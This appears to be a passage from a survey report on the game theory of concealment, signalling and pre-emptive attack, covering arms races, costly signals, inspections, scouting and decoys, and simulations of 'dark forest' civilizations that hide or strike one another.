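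In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. It could have claimed to know where the submarines were without explaining how, but Soviet leaders might not have believed it. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

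To decide whether to hide a capability, Green and Long suggest asking whether the government could replace it and how easily the enemy could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications. There was a strong case for hiding it, because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses the programme exploited fairly cheaply. In 1983, by contrast, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic, to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Revealing this ability was less risky because it was not unique and the Soviet air-defence forces would have been slow and reluctant to change their procedures.

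Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), applies the same two considerations to long peacetime rivalries. It argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the enemy can respond.

A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were real, while apparently feeding it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that secrecy can also hurt the military that relies on it, because a force that can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly in war.

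A party that keeps a capability secret still has to decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the psychologist Rumen Iliev, models this decision for attacks that exploit flaws in an enemy's computers. Using such an attack may expose the flaw, but the enemy may also find and fix it while the attacker waits. In the model, stealth (S) is the chance that the attack will still work after the attacker uses it, and persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work if the attacker waits. If V is the value of having a working attack, and future gains count as much as present ones, the attacker should use it when today's stakes are greater than (P − S)V.

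Suppose the stakes are 10 in one month out of ten and 1 in the others, and an attack that is used has a 0.2 chance of still working the next month (S). If an unused attack has a 0.9 chance of still working the next month (P), an attacker that waits for high-stakes months can expect to gain about 5.9 in total, compared with about 2.4 from using the attack every month. If P is 0.5, waiting brings about 1.9 and monthly use still brings 2.4, so the attacker should not wait. A defender that fixes flaws faster removes some attacks altogether, but it also gives its enemy a reason to use the remaining ones sooner and for lower stakes.

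### How looking exposes the one who looks

A party that hides may have to give up information, as well as trade, a deterrent or its rival's trust. For example, a submarine may have to avoid using active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. The target can hear the pulse from further away than the submarine can hear the echo, because the echo has to travel back and is much weaker.

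Planning software can treat looking as a move. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that doesn't know which of two places its pursuer is starting from. In a good plan, the drone turns briefly to check one of them and then chooses its route. Looking takes time in this example but doesn't give the drone away.

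*Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies a chase in which a pursuer normally cannot see the evader it is hunting. At any step the pursuer can ask for the evader's position, but asking reveals the pursuer's own position to the evader, which then shoots. The shot hits half the time at a set distance, a quarter of the time at twice that distance, and so on. The pursuer wins if it gets close enough to catch the evader, and loses if a shot hits it or it runs out of time.

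La Gatta and colleagues trained a pursuer called SHADOW by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One part steers, another decides when to ask, and a third estimates where the evader is and how uncertain the estimate is. They trained it for 20,000 rounds against an evader that was also learning, then tested it on 500 more. They compared it with seven other methods, including asking at fixed intervals and four other learning systems.

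| Pursuer's method | Catches the evader | Gets shot | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 18.4% | 0% | 81.6% |
| Asks at random, more often when a hit is less likely | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Asks every 20 steps | 48.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Asks every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Asks every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| MultiHead PPO (learned) | 27.2% | 5.6% | 67.2% |
| P-DQN (learned) | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
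| HyAR (learned) | 24.6% | 0.2% | 75.2% |
| LIAM (learned) | 57.0% | 42.8% | 0.2% |
| SHADOW (learned) | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

The pursuers that kept quiet rarely got shot, but they usually ran out of time. SHADOW beat the best fixed schedule by only 4.4 percentage points, but the schedule worked well only with the right interval. Lengthening the interval from 40 steps to 50 cut the schedule's success rate by more than half. SHADOW tended to request information when its uncertainty about the evader had been growing. When the evader could shoot accurately from farther away, SHADOW made fewer requests and made them from a greater distance.

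Predicting an opponent partly replaces observing it. La Gatta and colleagues gave a pursuer a component that predicts the evader's position. Against an evader that made no predictions of its own, the pursuer's success rate rose from 47% to 62%, and it checked the evader's position at 15% of steps instead of 24%.

SHADOW's lead depended on its opponent. Against an evader trained with LIAM, it won 29% of the time, slightly less often than a pursuer that asked at fixed intervals. La Gatta and colleagues note that penalizing the pursuer more heavily for getting shot could make it more cautious. The evader always fires when it can, so the game doesn't model a rival that might see the pursuer and hold back. The results are therefore much more relevant to how often to look once the two sides are fighting than to whether looking would start a fight.

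### Scouting and decoys

Armies also try to discover each other's plans. In *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024), two commanders each prepare one of two plans. The first commander wins if the plans match, and the second wins if they differ. Each gets a fallible scouting report on the other's plan, then decides whether to fight or prepare again. A battle takes place only if both choose to fight.

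Suppose the first commander's reports are right three times in four and the second's two times in three. The first commander then wins 60% of the battles. A naive commander would expect to win 75%, forgetting that the enemy also agrees to fight only when its scouts report an advantage. Commanders who make this mistake will be too eager to fight.

Better scouting on both sides makes a battle less likely in each round. The chance is 25% if the reports are no better than guesses and about 21% with the reports in the example. If both sides' reports were always right, it would be zero, because one commander would always know they were about to lose. Unless the reports are perfect, a battle will eventually happen if the rounds continue. The commanders in the model care only about winning, so it doesn't cover anyone who would prefer not to fight.

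If the first commander can force a battle, the second can no longer refuse when its scouts warn of defeat. The first then wins 75% of the battles, and the chance of a battle in each round rises to 50%. Kuhle finds that decoys, such as inflatable tanks, are most useful against an enemy that can force a battle. If a decoy replaces the real report one time in five and always points to the wrong plan, the first commander's reports are right only 60% of the time, and it wins 60% of the battles.

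Decoys that get through more often should sometimes point to the real plan. If decoys replaced half the reports and always misled, for example, the first commander's reports would be right only 37.5% of the time, and it could do better by assuming the opposite of each report. The second commander should therefore make these decoys mislead three times in four, which leaves the first with even odds. If the first commander doesn't suspect decoys, the second should make them mislead every time, and the first will then win only 37.5% of the battles it forces.

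## Whether a peaceful agent can prove that it is peaceful

Secrecy and decoys help a party that wants to mislead its rival, but a peaceful party usually wants its rival to know that it is peaceful. Saying so may not help, because an attacker could say the same.

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and −2, suppose one side says it will hold back. If it is telling the truth, it gets 4 when the other side believes it and −2 when the other side attacks. If it is lying, it gets 3 or 0 in the same two cases. It does better when believed either way, so honest and dishonest senders say the same thing and the listener learns nothing. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication especially hard in a stag hunt.

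Game theorists call a message cheap talk if any type can send it without giving anything up. *Dark Forest Theory* assumes that cheap talk between civilizations never carries information. An equilibrium like this always exists, since a sender has no reason to make its messages informative if nobody listens. But there can be other equilibria, in which different types prefer to send different messages.

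### How a few committed armers make everyone arm

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found an equilibrium in which cheap talk prevents most arms races. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. The two costs are independent and include political and moral considerations as well as money. The table shows one government's payoffs.

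| | Other builds | Other doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | µ − c |
| Don't build | −d | 0 |

Here µ is the gain from being the only side with the new weapons, and d is the loss from being the only side without them. A government whose cost is below µ builds whatever the other does. All the others would prefer that neither side built, but would build if they were sure the other would. If p is the chance that the other side builds, building is better when:

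c < (1 − p)µ + pd

Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.05 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Only the 1% of governments with costs below 0.05 are committed armers. But a 1% chance of facing one leads every government with a cost below 0.15 to build, which raises the share that builds to 3%. A 3% chance of facing a government that builds raises the share to 7%, and it then rises to 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%. An arms race is certain, although 99% of governments would rather avoid one.

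Let F(c) be the share of governments with costs below c. The process reaches everyone if, for every possible cost:

F(c) × d ≥ c

Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. The left side is what a government can expect to lose by staying unarmed if every government with a lower cost builds, and the right side is what building costs it. In the example, the left side is 2c, so the condition holds. When it holds, an arms race is certain if any share of governments, however small, is committed to arming.

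The condition fails if governments with low costs are rare enough. If only 4% had costs below 1, instead of 20%, and the rest of the distribution had a similar shape, there would also be an equilibrium in which almost no governments built except the committed armers. The chain of suspicion likewise depends on how many civilizations would strike even with very little fear.

### How cheap talk can stop an arms race

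Suppose each government says either "dove" or "hawk" before it decides whether to arm. A code in which tough governments say "hawk" and peaceful ones say "dove" doesn't work, because saying "hawk" would prompt the other government to arm. Tough governments would therefore say "dove" too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this code leads to an arms race with certainty.

In the code that works, the toughest governments talk like the most peaceful ones, and only those in between say "hawk". With the numbers above, it looks like this:

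| | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | Below 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| Share of governments | 7% | 11% | 81% |
| Says | Dove | Hawk | Dove |
| Builds | Always | Unless the other also says "hawk" | Only if the other says "hawk" |

No government gains by switching to the other message, as the expected payoffs of one government from each group show:

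| Cost of building | Payoff from saying "hawk" | Payoff from saying "dove" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very tough) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 (fairly tough) | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| 3 (normal) | −2.66 | −1.06 |

A very tough government mainly wants the other to stay unarmed, which happens 81% of the time if it says "dove" and 11% of the time if it says "hawk". A normal government finds weapons expensive, and saying "hawk" would start an arms race 89% of the time. A fairly tough government can build quite cheaply, so it mainly worries about misjudging what the other will do. If it says "hawk", it learns from the reply whether the other will build.

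After both governments have said "dove", each thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is very tough. That risk is enough to justify building for any government whose cost of building is below 0.85. But no government with a cost between 0.36 and 0.93 has said "dove", so the fear does not lead any others to build.

With these messages, neither side builds in 68% of cases, both build in 21%, and a very tough government arms alone against a normal one in 12%. Without them, both always build. If only one government in 10,000 were a committed armer, neither side would build in 96% of cases. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as committed armers become rarer.

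Normal governments sometimes trust a liar in this equilibrium, and Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable. Governments committed to arming won't identify themselves if doing so makes the other side arm, so any talks that sometimes prevent an arms race must also let these governments deceive someone.

The result also depends on both governments using the same code. In another equilibrium with the same two words, both sides refrain from building only about half the time, even when governments committed to arming are very rare. Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, and it can't solve the problem of false alarms from a faulty warning system.

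Baliga and Sjöström find all three kinds of government in history. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a one-year pause in building battleships, as Britain hoped to avoid a naval race with Germany. Germany responded like a hawk, and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect the limit. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and later reached arms control agreements with it. This last case fits the model poorly, because in the model a hawk gets peace only if the other side is also a hawk, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who signed those agreements, mostly talked like a dove.

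### Signals that cost a hostile party more

A party can also try to prove its intentions by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a hostile party. According to *Dark Forest Theory*, such a costly signal separates the two types exactly when it costs a peaceful sender no more than trust is worth and a hostile sender at least that much. If trust is worth 5, a signal that costs a peaceful party 3 and a hostile one 8 works. If it costs the hostile party only 4, both types gain by sending it, so observers cannot use it to tell them apart. Both may still have to keep sending it because silence would look hostile.

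The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that the weapons a state chooses can reveal its motives. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, then showed that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. His model has two rounds, in each of which both sides either cooperate or defect. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs:

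| Outcome for one side | Trustworthy | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects against a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates with a defector | −1 | −1 |

The first round is a test, with its payoffs multiplied by α to change the stakes. Let t be each side's initial trust, the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy. In a single round, a trustworthy side would cooperate only if t were at least one half.

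Suppose t is lower than that. For the first round to separate the types, trustworthy sides must cooperate in it and hostile ones must defect. In the second round, two sides that have both cooperated do so again if they are trustworthy, and everyone else defects. A trustworthy side then expects:

- from cooperating first: t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α
- from defecting first: tα

Cooperating is at least as good when α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t). A hostile side that pretends to be trustworthy can exploit the other in the second round, so it expects:

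- from pretending: t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α
- from defecting first: 2tα

Defecting is at least as good when α ≥ 2t. The test therefore works when:

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If t is 20%, α has to be between 0.4 and 0.67.

| Stakes of the test (α) | Trustworthy side: cooperate / defect | Hostile side: pretend / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 |

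At 1, the test is too dangerous for a trustworthy side to take. At 0.2, hostile sides give up so little by passing it that some of them do. If they all did, seeing cooperation would leave trust at 20%, and nobody would be fooled in the second round. In equilibrium, a quarter of hostile sides pretend, and seeing the other side cooperate raises trust from 20% to 50% instead of 100%.

For any level of trust above zero, some range of stakes lets a peaceful agent prove that it is peaceful. This counters the argument of scholars called offensive realists that signals of peace are always either too easy to fake to be believed or too dangerous to send. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. At 5% trust, α has to be between 0.10 and 0.11, and a government that slightly misjudged its rival's fears would miss it.

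Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. As it predicts, peaceful players were best able to identify each other at medium stakes. But players cooperated much less often than predicted, and low initial trust made reassurance harder at any stakes. Even the most credible signals left players quite unsure, so a signal can be good evidence and still fail to convince the person who sees it. The players risked much less than a government would, and it isn't clear whether higher stakes would make people read signals more carefully or trust them less.

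In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have given up much more by doing this than one with no such plans. But the Soviet economy was in trouble and the cuts were expected to save money, which made them weaker evidence of peaceful intentions.

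### Reassuring and frightening

A threat, like a reassurance, must involve a sacrifice to be believable. A reassuring act should require a sacrifice that a party wanting to attack would refuse to make, while a threatening act should require one that a party unwilling to fight would refuse to make. Giving up tanks can reassure a neighbour. Moving them to the border may convince the neighbour that a threat is serious, but it also gives the neighbour more reason to fear an attack.

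Suppose the neighbour will strike first if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 0.3, and it currently puts that chance at 0.2. A show of resolve that raises its estimate to 0.35 brings on the attack it was meant to prevent. But if the neighbour is an opportunist looking for an easy victim, giving up tanks may be a mistake.

Economists call hawkish acts strategic complements if they make the other side more hawkish, and strategic substitutes if they make it back down. In *The strategy and technology of conflict*, they are complements when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Reassurance is therefore most useful when weapons favour a surprise attack. A party that doesn't know which situation it is in can threaten to retaliate only if attacked. This frightens a rival that is planning an attack without giving a peaceful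 one a new reason to pre-empt, but it requires forces that can survive a first strike.

### Provocateurs and leaks

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) consider an extremist who can make a public statement or stage a public provocation before two leaders act. If hawkish acts are complements, a hawkish extremist can make both leaders more aggressive and leave them worse off. Each leader has to consider that the other now expects trouble, which gives both a reason to act.

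If hawkish acts are substitutes, a dovish extremist can manipulate the leaders, but a hawkish one can't. A peace movement, for example, may make its own government more dovish and the rival government more hawkish.

Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* reports that Baliga and Sjöström had in mind the 2008 attack on Mumbai, which raised tensions between India and Pakistan when Pakistan's president wanted better relations. They suggest that militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service provoke such conflicts on purpose, partly because conflict takes pressure off the extremists the service supports. The attack did not lead to war, so such a provocation can raise the danger of war without making it inevitable.

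A sincere attempt at peace can also do harm if it fails in public. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), members of two groups meet generation after generation, and each has only an unclear memory of the last encounter. Someone who remembers an attack can give something up to send a private reassurance. This prevents some conflicts from starting, even though hostile senders sometimes imitate it, but it does not shorten conflicts already under way.

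If private reassurances occasionally leak, people who come later can see whether they led to peace. A single public case can then make either peace or distrust permanent, depending on whether the reassurance worked. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless one public success would lead the public to forgive the other side. The effect is permanent partly because people in the model have very short memories and little besides the public record to go on.

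### Proof that shows an enemy where to strike

Inspectors can check what a country has built instead of relying on its word, but what they learn can also help a rival plan an attack, as the Soviet government said of Open Skies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country, and often no arrangement does both.

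In the hidden-arming game, the government strikes if it thinks the chance of a secret weapons programme is above 20%. Suppose it puts the chance at 18%, so it waits. The rival then admits inspectors, who find nothing, and the estimate falls to 12%. But the inspectors have also mapped the rival's air defences and command posts, which halves what the government expects to lose by striking. This lowers its threshold for a strike to 10%, so it attacks even though it now thinks a secret programme is less likely than before.

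Iraq had reason to worry in the 1990s that inspections would help its enemies attack it. American officials told newspapers in 1999 that the United States had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. American and British aircraft had bombed some of those services' buildings in December 1998. Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one of their cases, along with the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War.

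One solution is to let inspectors answer a narrow question and learn nothing else. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design. This works best when knowing the answer doesn't help an attacker. Knowing how many missiles a submarine carries doesn't reveal where it is, but inspectors can't visit a hidden factory without learning its location.

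Intentions are harder to inspect than weapons, but in theory some players could reveal theirs to each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither player can gain by submitting something else, so both cooperate. This requires each player to be sure that the code being read is the code that will run, and a government can't offer a rival any similar assurance.

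### Contact without a shared language

Diplomats can usually understand each other's words. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) ask what would happen if humanity made contact with a civilization and neither side could understand the other. They dispute an assumption often made by people who want to send messages into space, that the recipients could decode them. On the most influential view in the philosophy of language, they argue, words get their meaning from how people use them. A linguist can learn an unknown language by watching its speakers point, trade and react, but a radio message arrives without this context, and questions and answers would take too long to supply it.

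If so, the two sides could exchange signals but not hold a real conversation, and fear might push both towards the risk-dominant choice of attacking. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that spreading even the location of another civilization would be dangerous. But they call their game-theoretic analysis informal, make the conclusion conditional on their claim about language, and say only that the lack of communication "may" lead both sides to attack.

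The language barrier would rule out the code of hawks and doves, because both sides must know what the two words mean. It is less of a problem for costly signals, because an observer can sometimes judge an act without sharing a language with the sender. *Dark Forest Theory* suggests irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources or the disclosure of technology, but leaves open whether any of these could work between stars. The observer would have to know what the sender had given up and how much a hostile sender would have minded losing it. A gift of technology might also make the recipient's strikes more accurate. Dam classes a September 2026 preprint by Kwan Hong Tan, on the conditions for credible contact, as one of the models that assume each side knows who all the players are.

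According to Smith's *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, the psychologists Ilan Fischer and Shacked Avrashi argue that ignorance could even help. They reason that the less another civilization knows about humanity, the more likely it is to assume that humans think as it does, and so to cooperate. That assumption might reassure a peaceful civilization, but one that was planning an attack would presumably expect humans to be planning one too.

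## Simulations of agents that hide, grow and attack

A civilization's expectations of how a stranger will behave depend on how it thinks the stranger reasons. Most of the games discussed so far settle this by assuming an equilibrium, and give each side only one or two decisions. In a simulation, agents can grow, hide and attack over hundreds of steps, and the programmer can choose how far each one reasons about the others. However, the results hold only for the settings someone has run.

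### Planning against another planner

The standard model of planning with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent chooses an action, collects a reward that depends on the action and the hidden state, and uses a noisy observation to update its belief about that state. It looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. An ordinary POMDP does not represent what a rival is thinking, so the agent treats the rival's actions as chance events, like the weather.

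An interactive POMDP, a framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005, adds models of the other agents to the hidden state. A government planning this way would have beliefs about how many missiles its neighbour has, what the neighbour wants, and how many missiles the neighbour thinks the government has. It would then choose the best reply to what it expects the neighbour to do, without assuming that the two are in equilibrium. This is useful when a game has several equilibria and the players can't tell which one, if any, the others are following.

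The modeller limits these beliefs about beliefs by giving each agent a reasoning level. A level-0 agent acts at random. A level-1 agent assumes that the others are level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes that they are level 1, so it has to work out what they believe and want. When two level-2 agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is level 1.

Deeper reasoning has no general tendency towards peace or war, as the simple games from the start of the report show. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and −2, mutual attack is risk-dominant, so a level-1 agent, which expects a random opponent, attacks. A level-2 agent expects the attack and attacks too. In chicken, a level-1 agent expects a payoff of 1 from holding back and 0.5 from attacking, so it holds back. A level-2 agent expects this and attacks, and a level-3 agent expects that attack and holds back.

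### Two civilizations that grow at different speeds

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, built an interactive POMDP of civilizations in space. "Hobbesian trap" is another name for attacking out of fear. Each civilization sits at a random point in a square with sides of length 1, and has a technology level between 0 and 1 that grows along an S-shaped curve:

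τ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(t − T)))

Here t is the civilization's age, g is its speed of growth and T is the age at which it reaches 0.5. These differ between civilizations, so a young one can overtake an older one. Technology also sets how far a civilization can see and shoot, by the formula 0.1 × tan(πτ/2):

| Technology level | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

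The corners of the square are about 1.41 apart, so a civilization at 0.96 can reach everything.

At each step, one civilization chosen at random can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack immediately destroys a weaker target within range and otherwise fails. A destroyed civilization loses 1 point and starts again from age zero. The experimenters vary the reward for attacking. A negative reward is a penalty, which they think of as mainly moral. Hiding can also carry a penalty, and nothing else affects the payoffs.

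Civilizations know where all the others are, so they can hide only their strength. Observers within range see a civilization's technology level multiplied by a visibility factor, plus random noise, and hiding reduces the factor. If each act of hiding halved the factor, a civilization with a technology level of 0.8 would appear to be at 0.4 after hiding once and 0.2 after hiding twice, ignoring noise. Observers out of range see only noise.

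In the model, only the stronger civilization can hurt the other at any moment, so it leaves out the fear in Schelling's burglar story, where either side might fire first. It includes the fear that a weaker neighbour will one day become the stronger one. Kuusela and Roy call an attack made for this reason pre-emptive, but in the terms used here it is preventive.

### How the civilizations plan

No formula gives the best action in this model, so Kuusela and Roy wrote an algorithm that searches for it by trying out possible futures:

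1. The agent represents its belief as a large collection of possible worlds with different weights. Each one includes what the other civilization might believe.
2. A level-2 agent first plans on behalf of an imagined level-1 opponent. It uses the result to predict the opponent's actions in its own planning.
3. To try out a future, the agent draws one possible world and picks an action that has scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. It lets the opponent act, moves the world forward, generates the noisy observations each side would get and adjusts both sides' beliefs.
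4. The trial stops at an action the agent has not tried before, or when the future is too distant to matter. The agent estimates the rest by playing random actions, then works the result into the scores of the actions that led there.
5. After many trials the agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts the weights again.

Earlier algorithms did parts of this. The new one can handle continuous states and observations, such as a technology level of 0.37. But the computation grows quickly with the number of agents. If every level needs its own planning, two agents at level 2 require three sets of search trees, and ten agents require 91. Kuusela and Roy use two civilizations in all their experiments, which they justify by saying that interactions in their model are essentially pairwise.

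### Attacks without fear

The first experiment varied the reward for attacking from −0.2 to 0.1 and ran each simulation for 100 steps. At the start, neither civilization knew anything about the other's strength. When the reward was negative, the civilizations rarely attacked. When it was positive, attacks made up about half of all actions, because the stronger civilization attacked on almost every one of its turns and the weaker one had no targets within range. Hiding made up about 10% of actions whatever the reward.

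The second experiment tested a reward of exactly zero in more detail, with eight simulations of 200 steps at each reasoning level. The chance of an attack was about 25% at each step and almost the same after a peaceful step as after an attack, so attacks did not provoke further attacks. Kuusela and Roy mention that human wars also seem to break out at random and at a constant rate. But a series of coin tosses would give the same pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model captures anything about war.

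These attacks had little to do with fear. An attack carried a reward of zero, so it brought no direct gain or loss, and the stronger civilization attacked in about half of its turns, much as an indifferent agent would. Repeated attacks kept its neighbour so weak that it could not plan far enough ahead to see any danger. Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilizations, meaning those that don't mind destroying others, always create a warlike universe. In these two experiments, that result depends on indifference between attacking and not attacking, which a modest penalty for attacking removes.

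### When the weak may overtake the strong

The other two experiments do test fear. A weak civilization may overtake a strong one within a certain number of steps, and each has a belief about how likely this is. A level-2 civilization also has a belief about what the other believes. Kuusela and Roy computed only the first action that each should take. They compared selfish civilizations, which lose nothing by attacking, with "weakly universalist" ones, which lose 0.1. For the weakly universalist ones, an attack is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of later destruction by more than about ten percentage points.

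In the fourth experiment both civilizations are weakly universalist, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other is selfish.

| | Level 1 | Level 2, intentions known | Level 2, intentions in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, attacking is free | Always attacks | Always attacks | Not tested |
| Strong, attacking costs 0.1 | Attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it | Never attacks | Attacks in up to 23% of cases |
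| Weak, attacking is free | Attacks in vain or does nothing | Hides in 17% to 66% of cases | Not tested |
| Weak, attacking costs 0.1 | Mostly does nothing | Hides in up to 8% of cases | Hides in 31% to 50% of cases |

The second row depends on what the strong civilization assumes about its neighbour. At level 1, it thinks the neighbour acts at random and so may attack at any time if it becomes stronger. At level 2, it thinks the neighbour plans ahead. Once that neighbour became the stronger of the two, it would have nothing to fear from the other and would lose 0.1 by attacking, so it wouldn't attack, and the strong civilization can safely let it grow.

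That argument fails if the neighbour may be selfish, because a selfish neighbour loses nothing by attacking. The strong civilization never attacked when it thought its neighbour had less than a 50% chance of overtaking it. It attacked in 3% to 6% of cases when it put the chance between 50% and 75%, and in 14% to 23% when it put the chance higher.

Hiding is useful only for changing the other side's beliefs, and a level-1 civilization doesn't think about those. At level 2, selfish weak civilizations hid most often when they thought the strong one was unsure whether they would overtake it, possibly because an unsure opponent is easiest to persuade. Kuusela and Roy admit that this explanation is incomplete. The weak civilization expects a level-1 opponent that attacks if there is any chance of losing its lead, so hiding would help only if it convinced the opponent that there was no chance.

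### Whether deeper reasoning makes fear worse

Among civilizations that lose something by attacking, the strong one attacked at level 1 but never at level 2. When it was unsure of the other's intentions, some of the level-2 attacks returned. Kuusela and Roy did not run a level-1 version with doubt, since a level-1 civilization expects random behaviour whatever the other wants. The experiments therefore support the claim that an agent which reasons about others is more dangerous when it doesn't know what they want. This is narrower than the claim suggested by the paper's title, that reasoning about others makes an agent more dangerous, at least when intentions are in doubt.

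Even this result rests on little data. The confidence intervals for the strong civilization's attack rates extend almost 25 percentage points either side, so a single rate of 23% could be a chance departure from a rate near zero. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the attack rate was at least 14% in all four groups of cases in which the strong civilization was most worried and zero in all eight in which it was least worried.

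The rate of 23% is also surprisingly low. A strong civilization that is sure its neighbour will overtake it, and thinks the neighbour is as likely to be selfish as not, faces roughly a 50% chance of destruction. Attacking would prevent this, at least for a while, for a penalty of 0.1. Perhaps the danger is often too far in the future to count for much, or the search tries too few futures to find it. The 23% is the proportion of cases in which the algorithm rated attacking as the best action, not a deliberate gamble by the civilization. It could therefore change with the discount rate or the time until the neighbour catches up.

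Other limits come from the model itself. Attacks are instantaneous and always destroy a weaker target, and the victim can't retaliate, so deterrence has no role. The two sides can't communicate or make a deal, although Kuusela and Roy think civilizations might manage a simple message such as "I am not a threat". They also say it is clearly unrealistic to assume that everyone's existence and location are known. Their paper ends by recommending international alliances such as the United Nations to keep the peace, but the experiments didn't test this because, with only two civilizations, neither had anyone to ally with.

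### A hundred civilizations under natural selection

*Dark Forest Theory* includes two simulations of many civilizations that must first discover one another. In the first, which Ou calls the selection model, 100 civilizations live at random points on a surface without edges. Each inherits two traits, which determine whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes everything it finds. A fraction p are hostile and always strike.

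A civilization can find another only after the other's light has had time to reach it, and is much more likely to find one that broadcasts. Strikes travel at the speed of light and succeed with probability q. If a strike fails, the target strikes back. Each strike also reveals the attacker to everyone else with probability e. When a civilization dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be copied. Each trait has a 2% chance of changing at birth.

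Ou ran each setting 12 times for 3,000 steps:

| Setting | Broadcasting | Striking among non-hostile civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| Default: p = 0.1, q = 0.7 | Falls from 70% to 5% or less in every run | Falls to 2% or less in every run |
| "Hunting ground": p = 0.3, q = 0.95, e = 0 | Dies out when traits stop mutating | Between 15% and 85% in 11 runs, and a majority in four |
| No hostile civilizations, large benefits from contact | Most keep broadcasting | Not reported |

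The spread of silence fits the condition for hiding. The disappearance of striking is more surprising, because striking is risk-dominant at these values of p and q once two civilizations have found each other.

Ou explains that in this universe, civilizations seldom find each other at the same time, so most targets don't know the attacker exists. Striking them prevents few attacks, and a failed strike makes an enemy of a civilization that had posed no danger.

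Suppose, for illustration, that when one civilization finds another, the second has only a one in ten chance of ever finding the first. Then even if every civilization strikes whatever it finds, a given target has only a 10% chance of striking the one that found it.

| | Default | Hunting ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack needed to justify striking (1 − q) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of attack if only hostile civilizations strike | 0.01 | 0.03 |
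| Chance of attack if all civilizations strike | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the default setting, striking is a mistake whatever the others do. In the hunting ground, it is a mistake if the others hold back and worthwhile if they don't, so either striking or holding back can sustain itself. This matches Ou's four runs of the hunting ground with mutation switched off, in which striking took over completely in one and died out in the other three. If civilizations always found each other at the same time, the hostile 30% would be enough to make everyone else strike.

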